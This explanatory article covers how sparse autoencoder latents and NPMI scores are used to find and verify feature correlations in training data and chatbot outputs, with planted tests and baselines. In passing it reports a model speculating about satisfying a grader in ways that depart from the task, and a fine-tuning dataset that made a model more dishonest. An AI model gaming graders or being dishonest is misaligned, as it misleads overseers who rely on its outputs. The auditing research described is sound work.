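# Finding and checking feature correlations in a language model's activations when no answer has been planted

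## What is a feature correlation, and why is there no answer key?

A feature correlation in a collection of texts is a tendency for two properties to appear in the same documents more often than expected from their separate frequencies. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 10,000 of the prompt-and-response pairs used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. They found that signs of mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts went together with signs of "hope" in the responses. By reading the examples, they learned that this was because responses to maths prompts contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct", which nobody had told the search to look for.

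"More often than expected" means more often than by chance. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 documents contain a maths problem and 50 contain an expression of hope. If the two were unrelated, about 5 documents (a tenth of 50) would contain both. If 45 do, the properties are correlated, and a score such as normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures the excess on a fixed scale from -1 to 1.

Auditors of training data look for feature correlations because a model may learn a link that its developers never meant to teach. Auditors of model outputs look for them because an odd habit can occur almost entirely in one kind of use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 27 times its share of responses. OpenAI first measured the word because a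 safety researcher had noticed it a few times and asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics. By the time OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal used in training, it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5. A search over all pairs of properties might have found the link between the setting and the word without the researcher's lucky guess, though this is conjecture.

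The obvious alternative is to read documents one at a time, and laboratories do this at scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, in which another model summarised each transcript and rated it for surprising or concerning behaviour. The most notable finding was that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. This procedure suits behaviour that looks odd in a single transcript, but it can miss a correlation, because every document involved may look normal. For example, one maths answer with a polite closing phrase is unremarkable, and the pattern shows up only in a count over thousands of answers.

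### From activations to a labelled dictionary

Counting properties requires a list of them, and the method gets its list from inside a language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation carries information about the token and the text before it, but it is hard to read because a single number in the vector usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

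A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active units from a large dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The output $\mathbf{a}$ has one entry for each unit of the dictionary, called a latent. A latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. Each latent also has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder's approximate reconstruction of the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the sum of the directions of the latents that fired, each weighted by its latent's entry in $\mathbf{a}$,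 plus another offset.

Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and sparsity, meaning that few latents are active at once. One common version minimises $\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in the latents. Another version drops the second term, keeps the K strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, so without pressure towards sparsity the network could copy its input and we would learn nothing. With that pressure, in practice the latents often match one recognisable concept each, though the training objective does not guarantee this. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that the objective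 rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of any particular structure must be tested separately.

Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE has 65,536 latents. On average, 121 of them fire on each token, or about one in 540.

A latent starts as an unnamed number in a list. To name it, Jiang and colleagues use an established method. They show a language model ten texts on which the latent fires and ten on which it doesn't, and ask for a short phrase describing what distinguishes the first group. This phrase, such as "mentions of dogs", is the latent's label. The property that the latent supposedly represents is the feature, though some researchers call the latent a feature and the property a concept.

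A latent's label is a guess based on a handful of examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about when the latent will fire, and they consider the evidence weak if it consists only of selected examples where the latent fires. Unseen texts provide better evidence, including near misses where a wrong label would predict firing but the latent doesn't fire. Some latents also have no label. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, and they suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many latents for harmful content. If so, an audit concerning harmful content would lack labels for many of the relevant latents.

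If a researcher wants to know which texts mention dogs, asking a language model about each text is probably better than using an SAE. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the evidence that SAEs do poorly when the concept is known beforehand. On 113 text-classification tasks, for instance, classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built on the raw activations. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher cannot name the concept and needs a long list of candidates to pick from. This is the situation in a search for correlations nobody has thought of.

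In most interpretability work, the SAE is trained on the activations of the model under study. Here the object of study is text, so one model, which Jiang and colleagues call the reader model, can process all of it, whoever or whatever wrote it. They passed internet comments, encyclopaedia articles and the answers of rival chatbots through the same Llama model, which gave them one set of labels for all the texts. This also works for text from closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot obtain. However, a latent describes how Llama represents a text, so it gives no direct information about what happened inside the model that produced it.

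*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea, using latents from a separate model as tags on the transcripts of AI agents in training. It uses a dictionary of about 262,000 latents and keeps at most the 100 strongest on each token. It counts firings only on text that the agents wrote, leaving out the system prompt, environment messages and tool output. Researchers have to make that choice before counting, because a correlation between an agent's words and its instructions means something different from one within the agent's own words.

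### From a document to a row of ones and zeros

The SAE produces a list of latents for each token, and a correlation search needs one list for each document. This example uses an invented document, "Solve 2x = 6. I hope this is correct", and an invented dictionary of four latents. For simplicity, the equation counts as one token and the full stop is left out.

| Label of latent | Solve | 2x = 6 | I | hope | this | is | correct | Maximum | Entry |
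|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| algebraic equations | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 |
| expressions of hope | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1 |
| correctness of an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| mentions of dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value each latent reaches on any token. The second, binarising, replaces that maximum with 1 if it is above zero and 0 if it is not. The document becomes the row (1, 1, 1, 0). A second document, "My dog hopes for a walk", might become (0, 1, 0, 1). With the real dictionary, each row has 65,536 entries.

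The rows of a few thousand documents, stacked together, form a table of yes/no entries with one column for each latent. Two latents co-occur in a document if both have a 1 in its row, and a correlation is a relation between two columns. For the Tulu-3 data, Jiang and colleagues compared columns from the prompts with columns from the responses, so the unit was a prompt together with its response.

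The row doesn't record where in the document a latent fired, how often, or how strongly. A latent that fires once, weakly, in a 2,000-token text gets the same 1 as a latent that responds to a theme in every paragraph. Two latents can also co-occur even though they fired at opposite ends of the text, on unrelated subjects, and longer texts give every latent more chances to fire. This loss of detail is reasonable because columns of ones and zeros are quick to compare, but the table differs from what a person would report after reading the documents.

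### Three claims that sound alike

The claim "maths and hope are correlated in this dataset" can be about latents, text, or a model, and evidence that settles one version may not settle the others.

Call the statement about latents the firing claim: the two latents fire in the same documents more often than chance predicts. The table is all the evidence it needs. Anyone with the same reader model, SAE and texts can count the ones and get the same answer. (Whether the excess would persist in a fresh sample of documents is a statistical question on top of that.)

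The text claim is that the two concepts occur together in the documents. It follows from the firing claim only if each latent fires wherever its concept is present and nowhere else, and latents do neither reliably. The label may be wrong, so that a latent labelled "hope" actually fires on polite closings of any kind. The latent may also miss cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways this can happen: a concept can be split among several latents, or a more specialised latent can fire in place of a broader one in some cases. A 0 in the table is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent. Testing the text claim requires a person or model to read the documents and decide whether each concept is present. Peng and colleagues regard the ability to do this as a strength of using SAEs for discovery. Once the search has proposed a concept, one can annotate the text for it directly, without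 using the activations, so an unreliable latent does limited damage as long as the check takes place.

The most interesting claim, though, is the learning claim, that a model trained on the text has learned the link and will reproduce it. Reading the training data can't establish this. To test it, researchers have to vary the supposed trigger in new prompts and see whether the trained model's response changes, preferably alongside a comparison model that never saw the data. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on Tulu-3, and the model did produce the phrase.

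Training text can mislead readers about what a model will learn from it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated respect. They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that a dataset would induce. On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so these figures probably overstate how hard it is to predict the effects of ordinary training data. But Ye and colleagues also cite a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. A list of correlations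 found by reading the text may therefore include some that left no trace in the model and omit any that would match a habit the model acquired.

When the documents are a model's own outputs, the claim about the text is closer to what an auditor wants, because it already describes the model's behaviour. For example, the goblin figures showed where the word "goblin" clustered, but finding out why took further work on the training process.

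### Planted and natural data

A planted (or injected) correlation is one that researchers put into a dataset so that they can score a method on finding it. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian prose full of emojis or discussions of baseball rules in slang, and mixed ten such texts into 990 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. If a method doesn't find the pairing of Croatian and emojis, anyone can see that it missed a planted correlation.

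Even this answer key is incomplete, because the other 990 documents are natural text with correlations of their own that nobody has listed. When the search returns a pair that no one planted, the pair may be spurious or a real regularity of the Pile. Researchers can therefore count the planted pairs that the search misses, but they can't count its false finds unless they also build the other documents from scratch.

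Natural data, meaning text as it was collected with nothing added for the test, has no such list. Some datasets come with labels for one or two properties. For example, Jiang and colleagues used film descriptions tagged by genre to check a related method for comparing datasets. But a genre tag covers only a small part of what 61,521 labels describe, and those labels form about 1.9 billion pairs. Writing a key for a sample of 5,000 documents would require someone to decide whether each label's concept is present in each document, which is more than 300 million decisions. The key would still omit every concept that has no latent in the dictionary, and it would include the mistakes made in those decisions.

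It would also not show which pairs matter. Documents that mention dogs tend to mention pets, and that correlation is as true as any other. Jiang and colleagues looked for correlations that reveal a bias or an artefact of how the data was assembled, and they rely on a person to make the final judgement of relevance by looking through the top pairs and the texts they come from.

On natural text, we can't calculate a search method's miss rate, the share of true pairs it failed to return, because we don't know how many true pairs there are. We can estimate its false-find rate by checking each returned pair against the documents. That estimate is only as good as the check, and it doesn't cover pairs the search didn't return.

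## How does the search work, and what do planted tests show?

The search has to reduce about 1.9 billion pairs of labelled latents to a list that a person can read. It scores each pair by how strongly its two latents co-occur, then removes pairs that are probably uninteresting. Jiang and colleagues first described the search in an August 2025 post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, which their paper updates. They tested it on planted correlations.

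### Counting every pair

The search starts with the table of ones and zeros that the Llama SAE produces. Goodfire trained that SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations between people and chatbots, so its dictionary is probably richest in concepts that come up in chat. The interface for running the SAE accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang and colleagues chose texts shorter than that.

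Counting co-occurrences is simple once the table exists. Call the table $X$, with $X_{di} = 1$ if latent $i$ fires in document $d$. Then one matrix multiplication counts all the pairs:

$$C = X^\top X$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of documents in which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire, and the diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is the number in which latent $i$ fires. Prompts and responses have separate tables, and their product counts how often latent $i$ fires in a prompt and latent $j$ fires in its response. Separating them doubles the number of possible pairs to about 3.8 billion, because "maths in the prompt, hope in the response" is a different pair from "hope in the prompt, maths in the response".

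The researchers reduce the number of latents by leaving out those that fire in very few or very many documents, because their score can mislead at both extremes. In a related search for habits that had grown stronger over successive OpenAI models, they considered only latents that fired in more than 1% of documents.

The search also removes latents with syntactic labels. A language model reads each label and keeps it if it describes a specific concept, topic, object or style. It rejects labels about generic formatting, grammar or sentence structure, which apply to most writing. Rejecting a label removes every pair that includes it, so rejecting half of the labels removes about three quarters of the pairs.

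This second cut can remove useful correlations, because some dataset artefacts involve formatting. If every medical answer in a training set ended without a full stop, an auditor might want to know, but the filter would probably remove a latent for sentence endings. The correlation in the Tulu-3 data was a borderline case, since two of the prompt features were lists and LaTeX.

### Scoring a pair

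A raw count of shared documents would favour common latents, so the score has to compare the count with what chance would produce. Let $p(i)$ be the share of documents in which latent $i$ fires and $p(i,j)$ the share in which both fire. If the latents were independent, $p(i,j)$ would equal $p(i)\,p(j)$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

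PMI is zero for independent latents and positive for latents that co-occur more often than that. However, it has no fixed maximum. Two latents that always fire together have a PMI of $-\log p(i,j)$, which grows as they become rarer. Normalised PMI divides by this quantity:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

IDS Mannheim, a German institute for language research, credits this formula to a 2009 paper by Gerlof Bouma on finding words that tend to occur together. The score is 1 if the latents only fire together, 0 if they are independent and -1 if they never fire in the same document. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels.

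For example, if two latents each fire in 100 of 5,000 documents, each has a frequency of 0.02, so independence predicts 0.02 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 2 shared documents. If they actually share 60, $p(i,j)$ is 0.012, which is 30 times the 0.0004 expected under independence. The natural logarithm of 30 is 3.40, and $-\log 0.012$ is 4.42, so NPMI is 3.40 / 4.42, or about 0.77.

Jiang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.6 on natural text and 0.8 in their larger planted test. These cut-offs are hard to interpret directly because the overlap needed to reach them depends on how common the latents are. The table below applies the formula to two equally common latents in 5,000 documents.

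| Documents in which each latent fires | Shared documents expected by chance | Shared documents needed for NPMI above 0.6 | Needed for NPMI above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 38 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 669 | 837 |
| 4,750 | 4,512.5 | 4,690 | 4,724 |

At the top of the table, latents need only three shared documents to pass the lower cut-off, which is weak evidence. A latent that fires in 1,000 documents has to share two thirds of them with its partner. At the bottom, latents pass with an overlap only 4% above expectation, because $-\log p(i,j)$ is close to zero when nearly every document contains both, and dividing by it inflates the score. The search therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on latent frequency.

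PMI favours rare pairs, and normalising it does little to correct this. Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, tested this on words in the category names of French Wikipedia. The French words for "song" and "single" appeared together about nine times as often as the words for "mushroom" and "basidiomycota" (a group of fungi), but the fungal pair scored slightly higher on NPMI, at 0.92 against 0.91. PMI and NPMI also ranked 70,922 word pairs in nearly the same order, even though Role and Nadif had already excluded words found in fewer than 100 documents.

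They also examined a variant, PMI³, which raises $p(i,j)$ to the third power and so gives more weight to frequent pairs. For the word "football", PMI ranked "midfielder" first and PMI³ ranked "league" first. Both answers are valid, but an auditor looking for odd, specific habits would probably prefer PMI's list, even though it has a greater risk of including pairs that rest on a handful of documents.

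### Why not use a plain percentage?

Jiang and colleagues also considered conditional occurrence, which is easier to explain. It is the percentage of documents with latent $j$ that also have latent $i$, or the percentage of documents with $i$ that also have $j$, whichever is larger.

$$\text{CO}(i,j) = \max\big(P(i \mid j),\; P(j \mid i)\big)$$

In the example with 60 shared documents out of 100, conditional occurrence is 0.6. Its advantage is that it is calculated from two percentages, one for each direction. For example, the percentage of comments about a group that are offensive can differ from the percentage of offensive comments that are about that group, but NPMI gives the same number for both directions.

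Conditional occurrence can be high by chance because it ignores how common each latent is. Suppose one latent fires in 4,500 of 5,000 documents and an unrelated one fires in 100. By chance they share 90 documents, so conditional occurrence is 0.9, while NPMI is 0. Every very common latent would produce thousands of such pairs. When the researchers plotted both measures for a million pairs sampled from 5,000 Pile documents, many more pairs had high conditional occurrence than high NPMI. They found it harder to choose a threshold for conditional occurrence that would separate the interesting pairs, so they mainly used NPMI.

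The choice means that the search can miss rules that hold in only one direction. Suppose that latent $i$ fires in 50 of 5,000 documents, latent $j$ fires in 1,000, and every document with $i$ also has $j$. This is a perfect rule ("all texts with $i$ have $j$"), and conditional occurrence gives it the maximum of 1. But $p(i,j)$ now equals $p(i)$, and the NPMI formula reduces to

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log p(j)}{\log p(i)} = \frac{\log 0.2}{\log 0.01} \approx 0.35$$

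This is far below 0.6, and it is the strongest link possible between two latents with these frequencies, so a search with that cut-off can never return them. If one latent fires in 50 documents, the search can find the pair only if the other fires in at most 315.

Real text contains correlations of this shape. In a sample of internet comments annotated by a language model, about 90% of comments with profanity also expressed strong disapproval or contempt, but only 8% of the contemptuous comments contained profanity, and the NPMI was 0.41. A more worrying correlation could have the same shape, for example if commenters mentioned a small group almost only with contempt in a dataset where contempt is common. An auditor looking for such correlations would do better to also rank pairs by conditional occurrence, after removing the very common latents, or to compare each percentage with the overall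 frequency of the other latent.

### Removing obvious pairs

Jiang and colleagues compare the labels of the two latents to filter out correlations that a reader would expect, such as the one between dogs and pets. An embedding model turns each label into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for vectors at right angles. The search keeps pairs with high NPMI and a label similarity below 0.2.

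This filter is needed because Goodfire's dictionary contains 537 latents with the same label, "Offensive request from the user". They form nearly 144,000 pairs, and many of the latents presumably fire in the same documents. The filter removes all these pairs. But if offensive requests are correlated with some unrelated topic, that correlation can still appear in the list dozens of times, each time with a different duplicate, so counting the pairs in the list doesn't give the number of distinct correlations in the data.

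The filter assumes that two concepts with similar descriptions are expected to co-occur and two with dissimilar descriptions are not. Both parts of this assumption can be wrong. Some links between concepts from the same subject area matter. An auditor would want to know if a dataset's texts about nurses nearly always refer to women, or if its texts about economic policy nearly always favour free markets. But the labels in each pair are related, so their similarity might well exceed 0.2, and the search would then discard the pair before anyone saw it. Biases often take the form of stereotypes, which are partly links that people already expect and that embedding models therefore reflect.

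In the other direction, because the filter relies entirely on labels, it lets an expected correlation through if the labels use unrelated words for related things, or if one of them is wrong. For example, if a latent that fires on names for pets is labeled "affectionate language", its pairing with "mentions of dogs" would pass the filter and look like a discovery.

Some of these false surprises arise because both latents respond to the same word. For example, one latent is labelled "black holes" but fires on the word "black". In a collection of comments about race, it would fire alongside latents for race, and the search would return a striking link between race and astronomy.

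To catch such cases, the researchers return to the token-level activations, which record where each latent fired. They remove a pair if its latents co-occur mostly on the same token or on consecutive tokens, because then either the two latents represent one concept under two labels or a rarer word activates both. They use this filter for natural data. Pairs that link prompts to responses don't need it, because their latents fire in different texts.

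This filter can also discard real correlations. For example, an insulting adjective might often come directly before the name of a nationality in a collection. The filter could discard this pair because the latents fire on neighbouring words, even though the concepts are distinct and their correlation is the kind of bias an audit is meant to find. It therefore seems safer to put such pairs in a separate list than to delete them.

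A person then reads the documents behind the top remaining pairs and works out the concepts involved, which can be broader than either latent. Several narrow pairs may be examples of one general pattern, or a pair with strange labels may have a simple explanation in the text, as the Tulu-3 pair did.

### Testing the search with planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues planted three kinds of text: Croatian prose with emojis, baseball discussions in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The economics texts contain two correlations, since they link economics to both an academic style and a conservative slant, so there are four planted correlations in all. In the smaller test, with ten planted texts among 1,000, the search returned pairs relevant to the planted correlations, with high NPMI and low label similarity.

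For comparison, the researchers gave the same documents to a language model and asked it to name up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features, even small ones. They repeated this with the documents shuffled into ten different orders. The model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible. Document order doesn't affect the SAE search, because the search relies on counts.

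A second test used 10,000 texts, of which 10 to 100 (0.1% to 1%) were planted. The SAE search also recovered these correlations, with cut-offs of 0.8 for NPMI and 0.2 for label similarity. The share of returned pairs that related to the planted texts grew with the number of planted texts. This suggests that the matches were not coincidental, because coincidental matches would not become more common as the researchers added planted texts.

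The language model couldn't process 10,000 texts at once, so it received them in ten batches of 1,000 and could again list up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each planted correlation.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
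| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The model succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts at 0.2%, 10 at 0.5% and 19 at 1%. It did best with baseball and slang and remained poor at Croatian and emojis, which a human reader would easily notice. One possible reason is that it could give only ten answers per batch and used them for patterns that cover more of the documents.

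These figures understate how well the language model would do in practice. An auditor would read the answers for all ten batches, which is at most 100 correlations. At 0.5% and 1%, every planted correlation appears at least once in that combined list. At 0.2%, with about two planted texts in each batch, the auditor would have missed three of the four. The SAE search also pooled its counts over all 10,000 texts and could return far more candidates, and neither advantage comes from using SAEs. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of guesses and measure how far down each list the planted correlation appears.

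The baseline result also depends on the model used. The researchers mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and a stronger current model might do considerably better. The test therefore supports the claim that counting over a dictionary is more dependable than a single reading by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it doesn't establish that language models can't find the correlations.

The baseline also did poorly on data with no planted correlations. On the Tulu-3 prompts and responses, it did not find the link between maths and "hope". Many of the correlations it offered showed only that the responses did what the prompts asked. For example, requests for JSON, a data format, went with JSON output, and requests for translation went with translations. The instruction to look for meaningfully different features evidently did little to prevent this.

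### The same test with smaller dictionaries

A search over latents can find a correlation only if the dictionary has a latent for each of the correlated features. Jiang and colleagues showed how much this matters by repeating the smaller planted test with a different reader, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and took existing labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents.

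The larger Gemma dictionary recovered some of the correlations, but with much more noise than the Llama dictionary. The smaller Gemma dictionary recovered none. The researchers think it probably failed because it often lacked the relevant latents. For example, it had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

The comparison with Llama can't isolate a cause, because the readers differed in several ways. Gemma 2 2B comes from another model family, has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions. The comparison between the two Gemma dictionaries is more informative because the reader was the same, and it suggests that the difference in results came from dictionary size. A separate test on retrieving texts by their properties supports this. Performance improved with larger readers and larger dictionaries, but dictionary size had the larger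 effect.

It is unclear whether the smaller dictionary lacked a latent for Croatian or only a label for it. A latent that fires on Croatian and a dozen other languages might be labeled "non-English text". It could still be correlated with emojis, although more weakly, and a person who read the documents might notice that they were all in Croatian. The researchers knew that something was missing because they had planted the data, but in either case an auditor with natural data would have received a list without Croatian and had no reason to think that anything was wrong.

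### How far do the planted results carry over?

The planted correlations were about as strong as correlations can be. Every Croatian text that the language model wrote had many emojis, and both Croatian and emojis are rare in the Pile. If two latents both fire in the ten planted texts and no others, their NPMI is 1, the maximum.

A planted pair is much harder to find when one of its properties is also common in other texts. Suppose the ten Croatian texts are among 990 chat messages, and emojis appear in 10% of all the texts. Every Croatian text still has emojis, but NPMI falls to $\log 0.1 / \log 0.01 = 0.5$, so the pair misses both cut-offs. In the larger test, with 10 planted texts among 10,000, a latent that fires only in the planted texts can reach an NPMI of 0.8 only if its partner fires in fewer than 40 documents. The test could therefore succeed at this level only because the planted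 properties were rare elsewhere.

A natural correlation is also likely to be weaker than a planted one. If two latents each fire in 100 of 5,000 documents and share 30 of them, the overlap is 15 times what chance would produce. An auditor would surely care about that if the two concepts were, say, a religion and an insult. But the pair's NPMI is 0.53, so a search with a cut-off of 0.6 would not return it. Planting weaker correlations, with perhaps 20%, 40% or 60% of the Croatian texts containing emojis, would show where the method begins to fail. It would be equally useful to vary how common emojis are in the other documents.

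A language model wrote all of the planted texts to a specification, while the other documents came from the Pile. Such texts tend to share vocabulary, structure and level of polish, which gives the latents additional ways to fire together. A real pattern in training data may be spread over texts by hundreds of writers who express the same thing differently, so that no single latent covers all of them.

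The scoring was also approximate, because Jiang and colleagues judged whether a returned pair was relevant to a planted correlation by checking its labels for keywords. For Croatian and emojis, one label had to contain "croatian", "russian" or "slavic" and the other "emoticon" or "emoji". Accepting "russian" is reasonable, because a latent with that label may well respond to related languages. But for economics and academic tone, the keywords were "economic", "political" or "business" for one label and "academic" or "formal" for the other. A pair such as "business correspondence" and "formal language" would count as a success, and ordinary letters in the Pile could produce it without any planted texts. Keywords can also be too strict. A latent labelled "Balkan languages", for example, would count as a miss. Relevant pairs increased with the number of planted texts, which suggests that coincidental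 matches don't explain the result, but counting the matching pairs in the Pile alone would show how many coincidental matches there are.

Even if a search finds all four planted correlations, that does not show how many of the correlations it finds in natural text are true. It could also return ten thousand false ones, and they could not be checked against the answer key, which covers only the planted pairs.

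## How are correlations found in natural text checked?

When a search over natural text returns a pair of latents, someone has to check the documents to see whether the two properties really occur together. Jiang and colleagues had a language model do this. They ran their search on 5,000 texts from the Pile and 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a public dataset of internet comments labelled for toxicity. They then rescored the pairs it returned, using the language model's reading of the documents instead of the latents' firing, and called the new score verified NPMI.

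### From latents back to documents

The check begins with the pairs that passed both cut-offs, NPMI above 0.6 and label similarity below 0.2. Each latent in a pair gets a new label, because Goodfire's labels came from chat data and may not describe well what the latents respond to in internet comments. As before, a language model writes the label from ten texts in which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ten in which it doesn't. The model isn't told about the latent's partner.

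Next, Jiang and colleagues give a judge one document at a time with a list of the new labels, and the judge answers 1 or 0 for each label. Their instruction is lenient, since it counts a feature as present if the text has the property "or is related to the feature's concept". They used only 1,000 of the 5,000 documents because so many judgements are expensive.

The judge's answers form a second table of ones and zeros, with a column for each label instead of each latent, and NPMI is computed with the same formula. Suppose two latents each fire in 100 of 5,000 documents and share 60, which gives them an NPMI of 0.77. They would each fire in about 20 of the 1,000 judged documents. The judge might find the first property in 30 of those documents, the second in 25 and both in 10. If the properties were independent, they would share less than one document on average, and the verified NPMI is 0.56.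 The properties are therefore correlated in the text, but less strongly than the latents are.

Labelling the latents separately doesn't make the labels fully independent. If two latents fire together most of the time, then most of the ten texts used to label one also contain the other's concept. For example, a latent for insults that usually fires in comments about religion might be labelled "insults aimed at believers". The judge would then look for religion twice, and verified NPMI would be high partly because the labels overlap. Marking the firing tokens helps, since the labeller can see that the latent fired on the insult. Drawing some of the ten texts from documents where the other latent doesn't fire would help more.

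Pairs that passed the similarity filter under their old labels may also be too similar under their new ones. For example, the "black holes" latent that fires on the word "black" and a latent for race could pass the filter as a pair. With the accurate label "the word black", the correlation would be obvious, but the pair would now get a high verified NPMI. An auditor should therefore run the similarity filter again on the new labels.

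Conversely, the smaller sample can make the check reject rare pairs that are real. If a pair shares three of the 5,000 documents, there is about a 51% chance that none of those three is among the 1,000 that the judge reads.

### What the three baselines show

Jiang and colleagues compared their search with three baselines, because a verified NPMI of 0.5 means little unless we know what other ways of choosing pairs would produce.

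One control was 100 random pairs of latents, excluding latents that fired too rarely. These pairs went through the same relabelling and judging, and most had low verified NPMI. This rules out the worry that the labeller and the lenient judge would make almost any two latents look correlated. However, the random pairs may differ from the selected ones, for example in how common the latents are or how easy they are to label. A tighter control would keep the selected latents and shuffle their partners. It would need no new judgements, because the judge has already marked every label in every document.

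Another baseline was the language model that had been unreliable at finding planted correlations. It again named up to ten correlations for each batch of 1,000 documents, so it could propose at most 50 pairs per dataset. The judge then looked for both properties of each pair.

The last baseline was a correlated topic model, an older statistical method. A topic model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and describes each document as a mixture of topics. The correlated version allows some topics to appear together more often than others. Jiang and colleagues fitted 100 topics and counted a topic as present if it was among the five strongest in a document. This baseline used no judge, so its "verified" NPMI only measures how often topics share a document.

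The rule of five topics per document puts this baseline at a disadvantage. Every document contains exactly 10 of the 4,950 possible pairs of topics, so over 5,000 documents the average pair occurs together about 10 times. If all topics were equally common, each would appear in 250 documents, and two independent topics would be expected to occur together in 12.5. The average pair therefore looks slightly negatively correlated, because each topic in a document leaves fewer of the five places for the others. The topic model's low scores come partly from this rule.

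Jiang and colleagues plotted the distribution of verified NPMI for all four sources of pairs. The pairs from the SAE search generally scored higher than those from the language model and the topic model. The researchers also plotted conditional occurrence, the larger of the two percentages for a pair, which was also high for the SAE pairs. This second measure is important because the SAE search selects pairs by NPMI, so it should not be judged on NPMI alone.

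The comparison still favours the SAE search in one respect, because the SAE's pairs had already passed a cut-off of 0.6 on a closely related score, while the language model's proposals had passed no numerical test. An auditor who used the language model could easily verify its 50 proposals and discard the weak ones. The plot therefore shows that the SAE's list needs less filtering, but not which method leaves an auditor with more true correlations.

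Duplicate latents also make the plot harder to interpret. If 200 of the returned pairs are versions of "offensive language and religion", a single success is counted 200 times. The language model's proposals contain duplicates too. On CivilComments, it proposed a link between environmental issues and scepticism about scientific consensus three times, in slightly different words, with scores of 0.64, 0.52 and 0.51.

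### How many documents are behind a score?

For the language model's proposals, Jiang and colleagues published NPMI together with both conditional probabilities. These three numbers are enough to work out how many documents lie behind each score. The NPMI formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\log\big(P(i \mid j)\,P(j \mid i)\big)}{\log p(i,j)}$$

so anyone who knows the score and the two percentages can solve for $p(i,j)$, the share of documents that contain both properties.

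The paper states that the judge labelled a sample of 1,000, but some of its figures fit a sample of 5,000 instead. For example, the pair "critique of political correctness" and "defense of free speech or traditional values" has an NPMI of 0.590 and conditional probabilities of 0.222 and 0.182. Solving the NPMI equation gives a $p(i,j)$ of 0.0004. That would be 0.4 of a comment in 1,000, which is impossible, but 2 comments in 5,000. With a count of 2, the conditional probabilities match 2/9 and 2/11. Other pairs in both datasets also give whole numbers with a total of 5,000.

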